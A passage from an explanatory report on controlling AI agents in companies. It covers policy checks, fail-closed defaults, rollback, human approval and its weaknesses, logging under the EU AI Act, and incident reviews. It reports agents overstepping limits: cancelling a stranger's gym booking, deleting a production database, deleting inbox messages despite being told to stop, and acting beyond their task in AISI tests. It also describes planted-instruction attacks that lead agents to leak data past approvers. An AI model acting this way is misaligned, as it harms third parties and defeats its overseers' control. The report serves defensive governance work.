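Fatmi tested Faramesh on a single desktop-class computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 10. A million duplicate requests for the same action never made it run twice. Fatmi reports that every listed attempt to get around the check failed, but also gives a "coverage" of 99.93% in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that about seven in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permission. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test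 introduced deliberately, so it is unclear whether any of those actions really ran.

Neither system can determine whether the approved action was the right one. If the agent picked the wrong vendor before the manager approved the order, the grant ensures that the order goes to that vendor.

### Every route must pass the check

Like the policy engine, all of this works only if every route to the effect passes through the check. Wu and colleagues assume this about each deployment, since their rules cannot guarantee it. Fatmi calls the boundary non-bypassable by construction but also assumes that the systems carrying out actions obey its decisions, which is nearly the same assumption. The company therefore has to identify everything that can place an order or move money, and put each route behind the check or close it.

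### How much may change before the software refuses

Refusing whenever anything differs can stop a lot of legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measured how much for sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. Its experiments changed the data after the agent read it but before the agent acted on it. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an updated audit note, didn't affect its safety.

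Three checks each stopped every unsafe action that broke a condition the researchers had listed, but they differed in how many harmless cases they blocked. The check that blocked an action after any change anywhere blocked all of them. The check that blocked an action when the relevant record had a new version blocked 80%. The check that tested only the conditions that made the action safe blocked none.

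Checking conditions works only for the conditions someone thought to list. The researchers added five hazards from outside the list, such as an expired approval, and the third check let all five through. The two stricter checks stopped three of them. The procurement company could reasonably use a strict check for orders above EUR 5,000, because there are only a few a week and asking the manager again takes little effort. For dozens of small orders a day, checking the vendor's status, the price and the remaining budget is more practical.

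The check also has to be part of the action. When software checked first and wrote afterwards, and researchers forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check at all. With randomly timed changes, the rate never exceeded 0.2%, so ordinary testing could easily miss a gap that an attacker could target.

Relying on the agent for facts caused errors here too. When the version check used the version number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models got the number wrong. No unsafe writes occurred when the software recorded the number itself.

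The information given with a refusal affects what the agent does next. Small open-weight models tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. This fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. The rates may not carry over to stronger models. A message such as "The vendor's approval expired at noon" gives the agent a useful reason without revealing a spending limit.

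### When blocking does harm

Faramesh fails closed when it cannot complete a check. In Fatmi's tests, it denied or deferred the action in all 200 cases where the check timed out or someone had triggered the emergency stop. For the procurement agent, this mostly means late orders, though the company may miss an early-payment discount if the policy engine is down all morning. Anyone who can crash the engine can halt purchasing, so the company needs a manual procedure for urgent orders.

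Blocking can be much worse when an agent manages a safety system. Suppose the company also has an agent that runs the smoke extraction fans in its warehouse, and the policy engine stops responding during a fire. Failing closed would keep the fans off. Failing open, which means allowing actions unchecked, would let the agent start them, but it would also let a faulty or manipulated agent switch them off.

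No single default suits both actions. The company could let the agent start the fans without a check but require one before it stops them. A better arrangement would be for a simple controller connected to the smoke detectors to take over whenever the engine failed, so that the fans would not depend on the agent. Wu and colleagues point to established designs in which a trusted controller takes over from a less trusted one. They add that any such safe mode needs its own list of permitted actions.

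Qin and colleagues tested runtime checks on simulated robots. They chose to fail closed, accepting that this "may itself cause failures in time-critical operations". They also think reflexes such as avoiding a collision belong in the robot's own controller or in hardware, because even a millisecond's delay from an external check may be too long.

Somebody has to choose these defaults before the agent starts work. Otherwise, the default will be whatever the software does when a request times out. The system's named owner should choose the default for the fans on the advice of a fire safety engineer, since moving air can feed some fires and even starting the fans may be wrong. The finance director's authority to accept financial losses doesn't extend to risks to warehouse workers. The owner should record the choice in the deployment record, and staff should test it by switching off the engine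 during a drill.

### Making an action less final

A company can also arrange its tools so that a mistaken action does less damage or is easier to reverse.

| Measure | For the procurement agent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The purchasing system shows the order it would place | Prices or stock may change before the real order |
| Staged commit | The agent saves a draft, and a separate step sends it | Offers no protection once the draft has gone out |
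| Delay window | Payments wait until four o'clock, and staff can cancel them | Does nothing if nobody looks |
| Spending cap | Unapproved payments stop at EUR 20,000 a day | Limits the loss but recovers none of it |
| Backup the agent cannot reach | A nightly copy of the order records sits in a separate account | Misses anything entered since the last copy |
| Compensating action | The company cancels the order or asks for a refund | May need the vendor's agreement, or cost a fee |

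A delay window lengthens the time between approval and execution, so the recheck has to happen when the payment is sent, not when it joins the queue. After a dry run, the grant should cover the exact order that the dry run displayed.

A backup helps only if it exists before the action runs. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the software has saved the earlier state, and otherwise treat the action as if no backup existed. In their file tests, the software withheld the edit every time it could not save a copy.

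Restoring an earlier copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. The researchers could sometimes avoid this by merging the versions, which removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's changes to a different paragraph. When both had edited the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Comparing the data from before the agent acted with the data after recovery can miss lost work. In one database test, deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but also deleted a row someone had since added to that table.

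Compensating actions come from database design, where a long task is split into steps and each step has a matching action that offsets it. Kang and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a system that prepares these actions when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. An agent that had ordered laptops and then booked a courier would cancel the courier first.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and makes compensation part of the policy, so that permission for an action also covers reversing it and someone has to plan the reversal in advance. But a reversal, such as cancelling an order, is a consequential action too, and by the time it runs it may incur a fee or disrupt another agent's work. The company should check it against current facts first.

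*Revisable by Design* notes that software can always remove recent entries from an agent's context but can only partly reverse changes made outside it. Resetting the agent without reversing those changes is dangerous. If staff restore the procurement agent to its state before a payment, it won't remember paying and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to restrict such retries.

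Few systems can do much of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, especially for outside effects such as payments. Most of the systems it covers don't record which actions followed from which stored information. If a vendor's stored bank details turned out to be forged in one of these systems, nobody could list the payments that relied on them.

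None of the six measures can make a vendor forget a rival's price, give a supplier back the time for which it turned away other work, or heal an injury. Dry runs, drafts and delays can prevent these effects while the action is still pending. Once the action has run, the company can only warn or compensate the people affected.

### Recovery from physical actions

Robots clearly show the difference between recovering from an action and undoing it. Qin and colleagues point out that editing a record cannot cancel a physical change, so the system has to act again to make the situation safe. When their simulated robot, an arm on a mobile base, met problems such as failed grasps and blocked paths, it could retry a limited number of times, run a special recovery routine, return to an earlier safe state or ask a person to take over.

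The robot recovered in 90.7% of cases, compared with 38.3% for the better of two systems that only filtered actions beforehand. Returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time. Some actions, such as inspecting an area, had no earlier state to return to, and where a return was possible, each attempt succeeded only about 90% of the time.

That success rate was a setting in the simulation, and the study involved no real robots, so the figures are better evidence of how the design behaves than of how often an actual arm would recover. The recovery rate also stayed near 90% when the monitor that detects problems during a task was switched off, so it seems to describe failures the system already knew about. With the monitor on, the system still missed 38.7% of violations that occurred while the robot was moving. It detected only 24.8% of cases of a person coming too close, largely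 because that check was active only in settings marked as shared with people.

The right recovery from a failed grasp also depends on where the robot is. In a simulation, it can try again. Qin and colleagues suggest that a real robot holding something fragile may need to stop and wait for a person, because another attempt could break the object.

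## When a person must approve, and how approval fails

A robot that stops and waits for a person is safe only if someone comes, understands the problem and is free to say no. The same is true of the procurement agent when the policy engine holds a large order. Approval is a step that the other layers invoke. Management names the approver, the runtime layer holds the action, and the law sometimes requires a person who can override the system, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

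*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes what can happen without runtime enforcement. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only a guardrail, and nothing outside the agent required her approval before messages were deleted.

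The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the system needs approval. Otherwise, a planted instruction that changes the agent's task could also convince the agent that it doesn't need approval. IMDA adds that the system should deny an action by default if the approvers are unreachable, or if the action is new and no approval policy covers it. The procurement company should therefore name a deputy for the head of purchasing, so that large orders can still be approved when the head is on holiday.

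### What should trigger a request

IMDA suggests four triggers for human approval. The last column applies them to the procurement agent.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; actions that may create liability | An order above EUR 5,000 |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments | A message to a vendor |
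| Atypical | Using a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice the median length | A EUR 4,000 order from a shop that usually sells the company EUR 100 of stationery |
| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user chooses | A buyer who wants to see every order for her own department |

Applied literally, the second trigger would send every payment to a person, including the small ones that the company's daily cap already covers. The trigger for atypical actions is the hardest to build, because someone has to define what is typical, but it can catch orders that a fixed threshold misses. User-defined triggers should only add to the company's own, because a buyer in a hurry would remove triggers if allowed to.

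Some systems let one approval cover later actions. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a command can last for a whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, CodeBuddy can ask again. Reusing approvals saves a lot of clicking on routine commands, but it is a poor model for payments, because approving one invoice is no reason to approve the next.

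### Several agents, then a person

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes goes ahead, and that a person also approve it if the stakes are high. The procurement company could require agreement among several agents for orders between EUR 2,000 and EUR 5,000, which nobody currently reviews.

How much this helps depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad orders will get past both. If they use the same model and read the same forged quote, they may miss nearly all the same orders, and the second agent adds almost nothing. Giving them different evidence should help. One could check the contract and the other the vendor directory. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus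 mechanisms, so the agent that proposes an order shouldn't vote on it.

A manager asked to approve an order may take the matter as settled after reading "two agents approved this order". The approval request should show what each agent checked, so that the manager can see what nobody has checked yet.

### How much reviewing a company can do

To estimate the total time spent on approvals, suppose a company's agents take 4,000 actions a day and each approval takes three minutes.

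| Share sent for approval | Requests a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 400 | 20 hours |

At 10%, approvals would occupy two and a half people full time. For the procurement agent alone, approving about ten vendor messages a day and a few large orders a week takes only about half an hour a day.

A company could cut review time by reviewing faster, but it would probably miss more problems. It could also send fewer actions for approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that this moves the work of checking without removing it, because someone still has to set the agent's authority beforehand, keep enough evidence to notice problems during the task, and check and repair the results afterwards. A company that cuts its requests from 400 to 80 should expect to spend some of the 16 hours it saves on these jobs.

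### What the approver needs to see

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, stating the risk, and leaving out long logs and raw data. It also suggests letting people edit a complex plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and requiring a written reason for decisions on high-risk actions.

A short approval request can leave out the fact that makes an action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the approver has no reason to object.

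Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of request, with 20 people for each kind. Each volunteer decided on twelve actions, some of them in procurement. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the request contained | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
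| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last version shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. It is unclear whether arranging them better helped, because the plausible effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the last two versions did equally badly, each with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

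Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. Their conditions were also unusually favourable, because half of the actions they reviewed were unsafe, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than a manager who sees one bad order a month.

Like the policy engine, the approver needs facts from the systems involved, not from the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza. One participant added garlic puffs and fries, then read in the agent's log that the cart held three items and believed it, although the cart held only two.

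### Do people notice bad actions?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong labels suggested by an AI system when correcting them took extra effort. Approvers are prone to the same mistake if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation. IMDA's suggestion of a written reason avoids this because the approver has to write one either way.

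Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands is better evidence. The website Hyrax reports that people blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default, and a developer approving commands is in a different position from a manager spending EUR 40,000. Still, a single reviewer handling the 80 requests in the earlier example would pass 50 well before the end of the day.

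A better display doesn't necessarily solve this. In another study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The interface study was small, and its participants checked answers to questions instead of approving actions.

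Oversight can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used websites with manipulative designs, doing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, while many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result. A head of purchasing who knows the vendors may therefore do better than a volunteer. But experts can still show the bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which automation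 bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made when reading knee scans with AI assistance.

### Checking the approvers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control and calls for direct testing of its timing, effectiveness and failure modes. This is sensible because reviewers can miss problems, and a company needs to measure what they miss.

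IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Very few rejections or very quick responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

Response time and rejection rate can both mislead. The volunteers who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds, perhaps because they had so little to read, so a quick response may reflect a poor request. A low rejection rate may mean that the agent makes few bad requests. Suppose the head of purchasing reviews 150 large orders a year and one of them is bad. A perfect approver would reject only one more order than someone who never looked, so the company could learn almost nothing from the rejection rate about how carefully the head of purchasing checks orders.

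The company could learn more by planting test requests, such as an order with the wrong vendor number, taken from a vendor with a similar name, or an invoice it has already paid. If the head of purchasing approves four out of ten, the company knows it has a problem without having lost any money. The policy engine has to block these test requests even if they are approved.

### Approving the action, the limits or the path

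*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing actions one at a time cannot be the main form of oversight for agents. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing patterns afterwards comes too late for some harms. The paper proposes adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms before the agent starts. The terms cover the task's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. The person later inspects what the agent did and revises the terms.

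In one example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting has a good reason, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. No single refusal would have looked wrong to an approver. A procurement agent that always passes over small suppliers has the same fault.

Yan tested part of this idea by giving 113 people a simulated day with an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. A third set a rule beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

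The people who wrote rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those asked to approve each action and 54% for those who had the model's help. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The main reason the rule writers blocked fewer is that 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

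This is evidence against vague rules more than against setting limits in advance. A limit such as "at most 40 laptops at no more than EUR 1,050 each" leaves much less open to interpretation than "ask before spending money." The participants were also consumers choosing among three settings, whereas a company can write detailed limits and test them before the agent starts.

Kaptein and colleagues object to relying on approval for a different reason. The approver judges whether an action is acceptable now, but the execution path may already contain a violation. An attacker can also lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look harmless. They therefore treat approval as another step in the path, and want the policy engine to check the path before requesting approval.

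Suppose the procurement agent proposes to buy 40 laptops for EUR 40,000. Two days earlier, it told the vendor the price had to be below EUR 1,010 each, a rival's confidential price. A colleague approved that message because nothing in it looked secret.

A manager who is asked to approve only the order can catch some important mistakes. She may know that the department has cancelled the project that needed the laptops, which no limit or log would show. But the vendor is approved, the price is good and the budget is sufficient, so she will probably approve the order without learning about the leak.

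Limits set beforehand would stop the agent from ordering 60 laptops or splitting the purchase, if the engine enforces them. They could also forbid revealing a rival's price, but the agent has already broken that rule in a way nobody recognised. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documents of this kind can create an illusion of control. Their account covers only one person overseeing an agent and leaves organisations for later work, so it doesn't settle what happens if the head of purchasing and the finance director want different limits.

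Checking the path would show that the agent had read the rival's contract before it wrote to the vendor, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a leak. Hossain and colleagues found that software which tracked where information came from cut unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one small model, without any human decision. It also reduced completed legitimate tasks from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest leaving clear cases to the software and sending people the cases it can't decide.

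The three approaches are compatible, and Baum and colleagues present theirs as a complement to reviewing actions. The practical disagreement is over where to direct people's limited attention. For small orders, the company should focus it on the limits. An order for EUR 40,000 is rare and large enough to justify all three approaches. The engine checks the limits and the path, and the manager then sees the exact order together with anything suspicious in its history.

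In this case, she would see that the agent had read a rival's contract before negotiating. The leak would remain a problem whether she approved or refused the order. Someone else should decide whether to tell the rival and reopen the bidding, because a manager who needs 40 laptops by Monday has a reason to let the matter drop.

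## Records, incident reports and changes after deployment

Someone at the procurement company now has to decide whether to tell the rival vendor that the agent disclosed the vendor's price. They need to know what the agent read, what it wrote, who approved the message and whether it went out. The company needs a record that its systems made at the time, because the agent's account may be wrong and the colleague who approved the message may not remember it.

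### What a record of one action contains

For the message that leaked the price, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Procurement agent, release 14, with the model version | Nobody can tell whether an update caused the leak |
| Person represented | The buyer who asked for 40 laptops | The agent seems to have acted for nobody |
| Proposed action | `send_message` to the vendor, with the full text | Staff know that a message went out but not what it revealed |
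| Facts used | Vendor approved; AI notice present | Nobody can repeat the decision |
| Rule version | Messaging rules, version 7 | An auditor may judge the decision by later rules |
| Decision | Ask a person | Staff can't tell a permitted action from an unchecked one |
| Approver | A colleague in purchasing, with a copy of the request she saw | The company can't tell a careless approval from a poor request |
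| Result | Mail server accepted the message at 14:07 | Staff don't know whether there is anything to put right |

These entries suggest that the colleague was not careless. The engine had checked only the vendor's status and the AI notice, and her copy of the request did not show where the price came from. An investigator would find the source in the agent's earlier steps, where it opened the rival's contract eleven minutes before writing the message. Each record therefore also needs a task number that links it to the rest of the execution path.

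No standard prescribes this exact list. The person the agent represents is probably the easiest field to lose, because a request passes through several programs and each may log only the program that called it. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) recommends recording the person, the agent and the workload (the running software that carries out the request) separately in every authorisation log. If they all appear under one shared account, the mail server's log can't show which buyer the agent was working for.

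The recorded facts should be the values the engine saw, not just a link to their source. If the vendor loses its approved status next week, an auditor who follows a link to the directory will wrongly conclude that the engine let an unapproved vendor through.

It is safer for the software to record the decision before the agent acts and add the result afterwards. If it writes the whole record after the action, a crash can leave a payment with no record. When the decision is already stored, staff can see that the result is missing and check whether the payment went through. The result should come from the bank or the mail server, because an agent can report success when nothing happened.

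### Who reads the records

Engineers will usually be the first to read the records. They need the whole execution path, including what each tool returned, to reproduce a fault. An auditor is more likely to take a sample of fifty decisions and rerun each one under the rule version that applied on the day it was made.

Regulators may need records that a company would otherwise delete. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow the AI Office to order companies under its supervision to keep any data and documents it needs to assess their compliance with the Act. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the system. A court will want to know whether anyone could have altered the record, and what the approver knew when she approved the message.

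Not all of these readers should see everything. The record of the leak contains the rival's price, so opening it to the whole purchasing department would spread that price further. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends defining who can access logs and under what conditions. The company could keep message text in a restricted store and show most readers only the other fields.

Detailed records can also become evidence against the company, so its lawyers have a reason to want fewer of them. But without records, the company could not show the rival that the agent had revealed only one price, not the whole contract. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can also presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

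### Logging, monitoring and serious incidents under the AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act deal with records and incidents. They apply to the copy of the agent that sorts job applications, but not to the procurement agent itself, because it isn't high-risk.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, so the provider of a hiring agent has to decide which fields to log.

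Standards should eventually help, but neither of the two drafts that Nannini and colleagues list as covering logging, one of them devoted to it, was final in April 2026. In the meantime, appliedAI Institute suggests recording inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and users' changes. Those changes would be particularly useful in hiring, since a manager who keeps restoring applicants the agent rejected may have noticed a fault. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short to reveal a bias that shows up only over a year of hiring.

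Article 72 covers monitoring after sale. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the analysis includes the system's interactions with other AI systems. The provider must base this work on a written plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template.

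The deployer holds much of the necessary data. The provider of the hiring agent can count how many applicants the agent recommended, but only the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired. The provider should therefore secure access to that data in the contract, because getting it may be difficult once something has gone wrong.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025), by the law firm OlarteMoure, lists the kinds of harm involved: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The Act's definition covers only incidents that directly or indirectly lead to such harm, so providers don't have to report an action that a policy engine blocked in time. The law firm's summary also includes harm that a system "may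 cause", which the Act's definition does not.

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

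These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it can send an incomplete report first. The report normally goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, but providers under the AI Office's supervision report to that office. The draft template in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable. A long gap between detecting the incident and realising it was reportable would be hard to explain.

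After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Corrective actions such as clearing an agent's memory or rewriting its instructions could destroy evidence. The provider can save a copy of the memory, instructions and logs, and stop the agent without changing it by withdrawing its credentials.

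The starting dates are partly unclear. Article 12 will apply from the same time as the other high-risk duties, which is December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 for Articles 72 and 73. The amendments support that date, because they postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX.

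However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, and so have the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check, so it is hard to see which provider of a hiring agent would have to report an incident before December 2027. Providers should still prepare their logs and procedures now, because they can't create missing logs afterwards.

### Three incidents and the layers that should have held

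The Australian gym case began with an ordinary request to book a class. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber emergency response team, reports that the user ran a Claude model through OpenClaw. According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the user was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had tested this on the person first in line.

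The gym's system did not check that the person cancelling a reservation owned it. This check belonged in the gym's cybersecurity baseline, and the gym was best placed to make it because its system recorded who owned each reservation. The Australian Signals Directorate advises online services to have appropriate authentication, but authentication only establishes who is making a request. The gym also needed to limit which reservations each user could cancel.

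The user's side also lacked a control. A runtime rule that held every cancellation for approval would have let the user refuse, provided the request showed whose place he was about to take. He had asked whether something was possible, and the agent did it. Anthropic's automated reviewer has made similar mistakes about what users had agreed to.

Accounts of the case differ on how early the bookings were. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts them months beyond the gym's limit, while Schneier and AUSCERT describe them as weeks early. Checking the gym's own log could settle this.

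Information Age's *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that after a coding agent running on Claude 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, the agent admitted it had "violated every principle" it was given. The model generated this admission after the event, so it doesn't establish what caused the deletion. A company that took it as the explanation might respond with stricter instructions without finding the actual cause.

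The overly broad access token that the agent found is a better place to look for the failure. The cybersecurity baseline should have prevented the deletion, because a token without deletion rights would have blocked it whatever command the agent issued. Even with the broad token, a runtime check on deletions could have caught the command, and a backup in a separate account would have limited the damage.

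The token could also have made the records misleading. If Railway, the hosting company, logged callers only by their tokens, the deletion would have looked like the work of the token's owner. Bhushan wants people and agents logged separately to avoid this problem. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for a time, which also protects customers whose own controls fail.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some agents in its tests had acted outside their task, using access wider than the authority AISI meant to give them. Bhushan calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, in which an agent breaks through security controls. A stronger barrier around the test systems would not have helped, because AISI had deliberately allowed the internet access that the agents used.

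AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies gaps in more than one layer. The baseline lacked detailed limits on which outside systems the agents could reach. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live and block out-of-scope actions, so general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the fact. The earliest failure was in management. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a positive justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring.

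Three incidents can't show how often agents cause harm or which layer fails most often. The public heard about them because something went visibly wrong. Companies rarely report it when a policy engine blocks a deletion, and nobody can report harm that goes unnoticed. AISI is unusual in giving a total. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but it had switched off some of the developers' safeguards and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

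Hindsight also makes a control that was missing in an incident look more reliable than it may be. Another company could have had the same control and still suffered a failure that was never published. Mandatory reporting under the AI Act will help only partly, because it leaves out near misses. A company's own records are a better basis for judging its controls, because they include blocked actions and the thousands that caused no trouble.

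### Using records to change the other layers

Blocked actions can show that a rule needs changing. Suppose the procurement engine refused 30 orders last month because the vendors' approvals had lapsed, and staff later renewed all of those approvals. The engine applied the rule correctly but held up legitimate purchases. The purchasing department could renew approvals earlier, or the engineers could make the engine delay such orders instead of refusing them.

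Before the new rule takes effect, the engineers can run last month's recorded requests through it and list every decision that would change. If the new rule would also not have refused an order to a vendor suspended for fraud, they can correct it first. This test works only if the records contain the facts that the new rule needs. It also can't show how the agent will react to the change. Once its orders are no longer refused, the agent may propose more of them to vendors with lapsed approvals, so somebody should monitor its orders for the first few weeks.

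When someone asks to loosen a rule, a different person should have to approve the change, and the agent must not have permission to edit the rules. The company should keep the old version so it can explain past decisions and restore that version if the new one causes trouble.

A near miss may be a reason to move an action to a stricter tier. In one hypothetical case, a forged letter persuades staff to change a vendor's bank details, and two days later the agent pays EUR 4,800 into the new account. Someone in finance happens to phone the vendor, and the bank recalls the money an hour before the deadline. Although the company lost nothing and the engine's record shows that the payment followed every rule, the company should still move payments to recently changed accounts from Tier 1 to Tier 2, so that a person approves each one.

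No software would have flagged that payment, so the company depends on the employee to report it. Staff need a quick way to attach a note to a record, and they are unlikely to use it if they expect to be blamed for the forged letter.

Other changes require the company to repeat tests that the agent has already passed.

| What changed | What to test again | Who else should review it |
|---|---|---|
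| Language model | Forbidden actions, planted instructions and ordinary tasks | Management, and legal staff if the system is high-risk |
| System prompt | How often the agent attempts forbidden actions | Product team |
| Tool or permission | The worst effect the tool can have, and any route around the engine | Security team |
| Runtime rule | Last month's requests, together with the other rules | The department that owns the limit |
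| Purpose | Everything, after a new legal classification | Legal staff and management |

A new model needs fresh tests even if it is better than the old one. It may make fewer mistakes with invoices but use its access in ways the old model never did, which is why AISI's earlier judgement about internet access went out of date. The company should therefore review the agent's permissions as well as its accuracy. For the hiring agent, legal staff must also decide whether the update is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment.

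These tests need enough runs to detect a difference, because an agent may act differently each time. If the old model attempts a forbidden payment in 2 of 100 runs and the new one in 5 of 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 20 and 50 attempts in 1,000 runs each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Suppliers sometimes replace a model without telling their customers. If the software gets the exact model version from the supplier and stores it with every action, the company can see when the version changed and compare the agent's behaviour before and after. If the new model does worse, the company can go back to the old one. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the company can instead stop the agent from paying invoices and repeat the month of supervised trials with the new one.

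## Assigning each control to a layer

The procurement company could put a new rule for its agent in the agent's instructions, the access settings, the policy engine or a manager's quarterly review. So far it has decided case by case. In April 2026 Koch proposed a general method for deciding where each rule should go.

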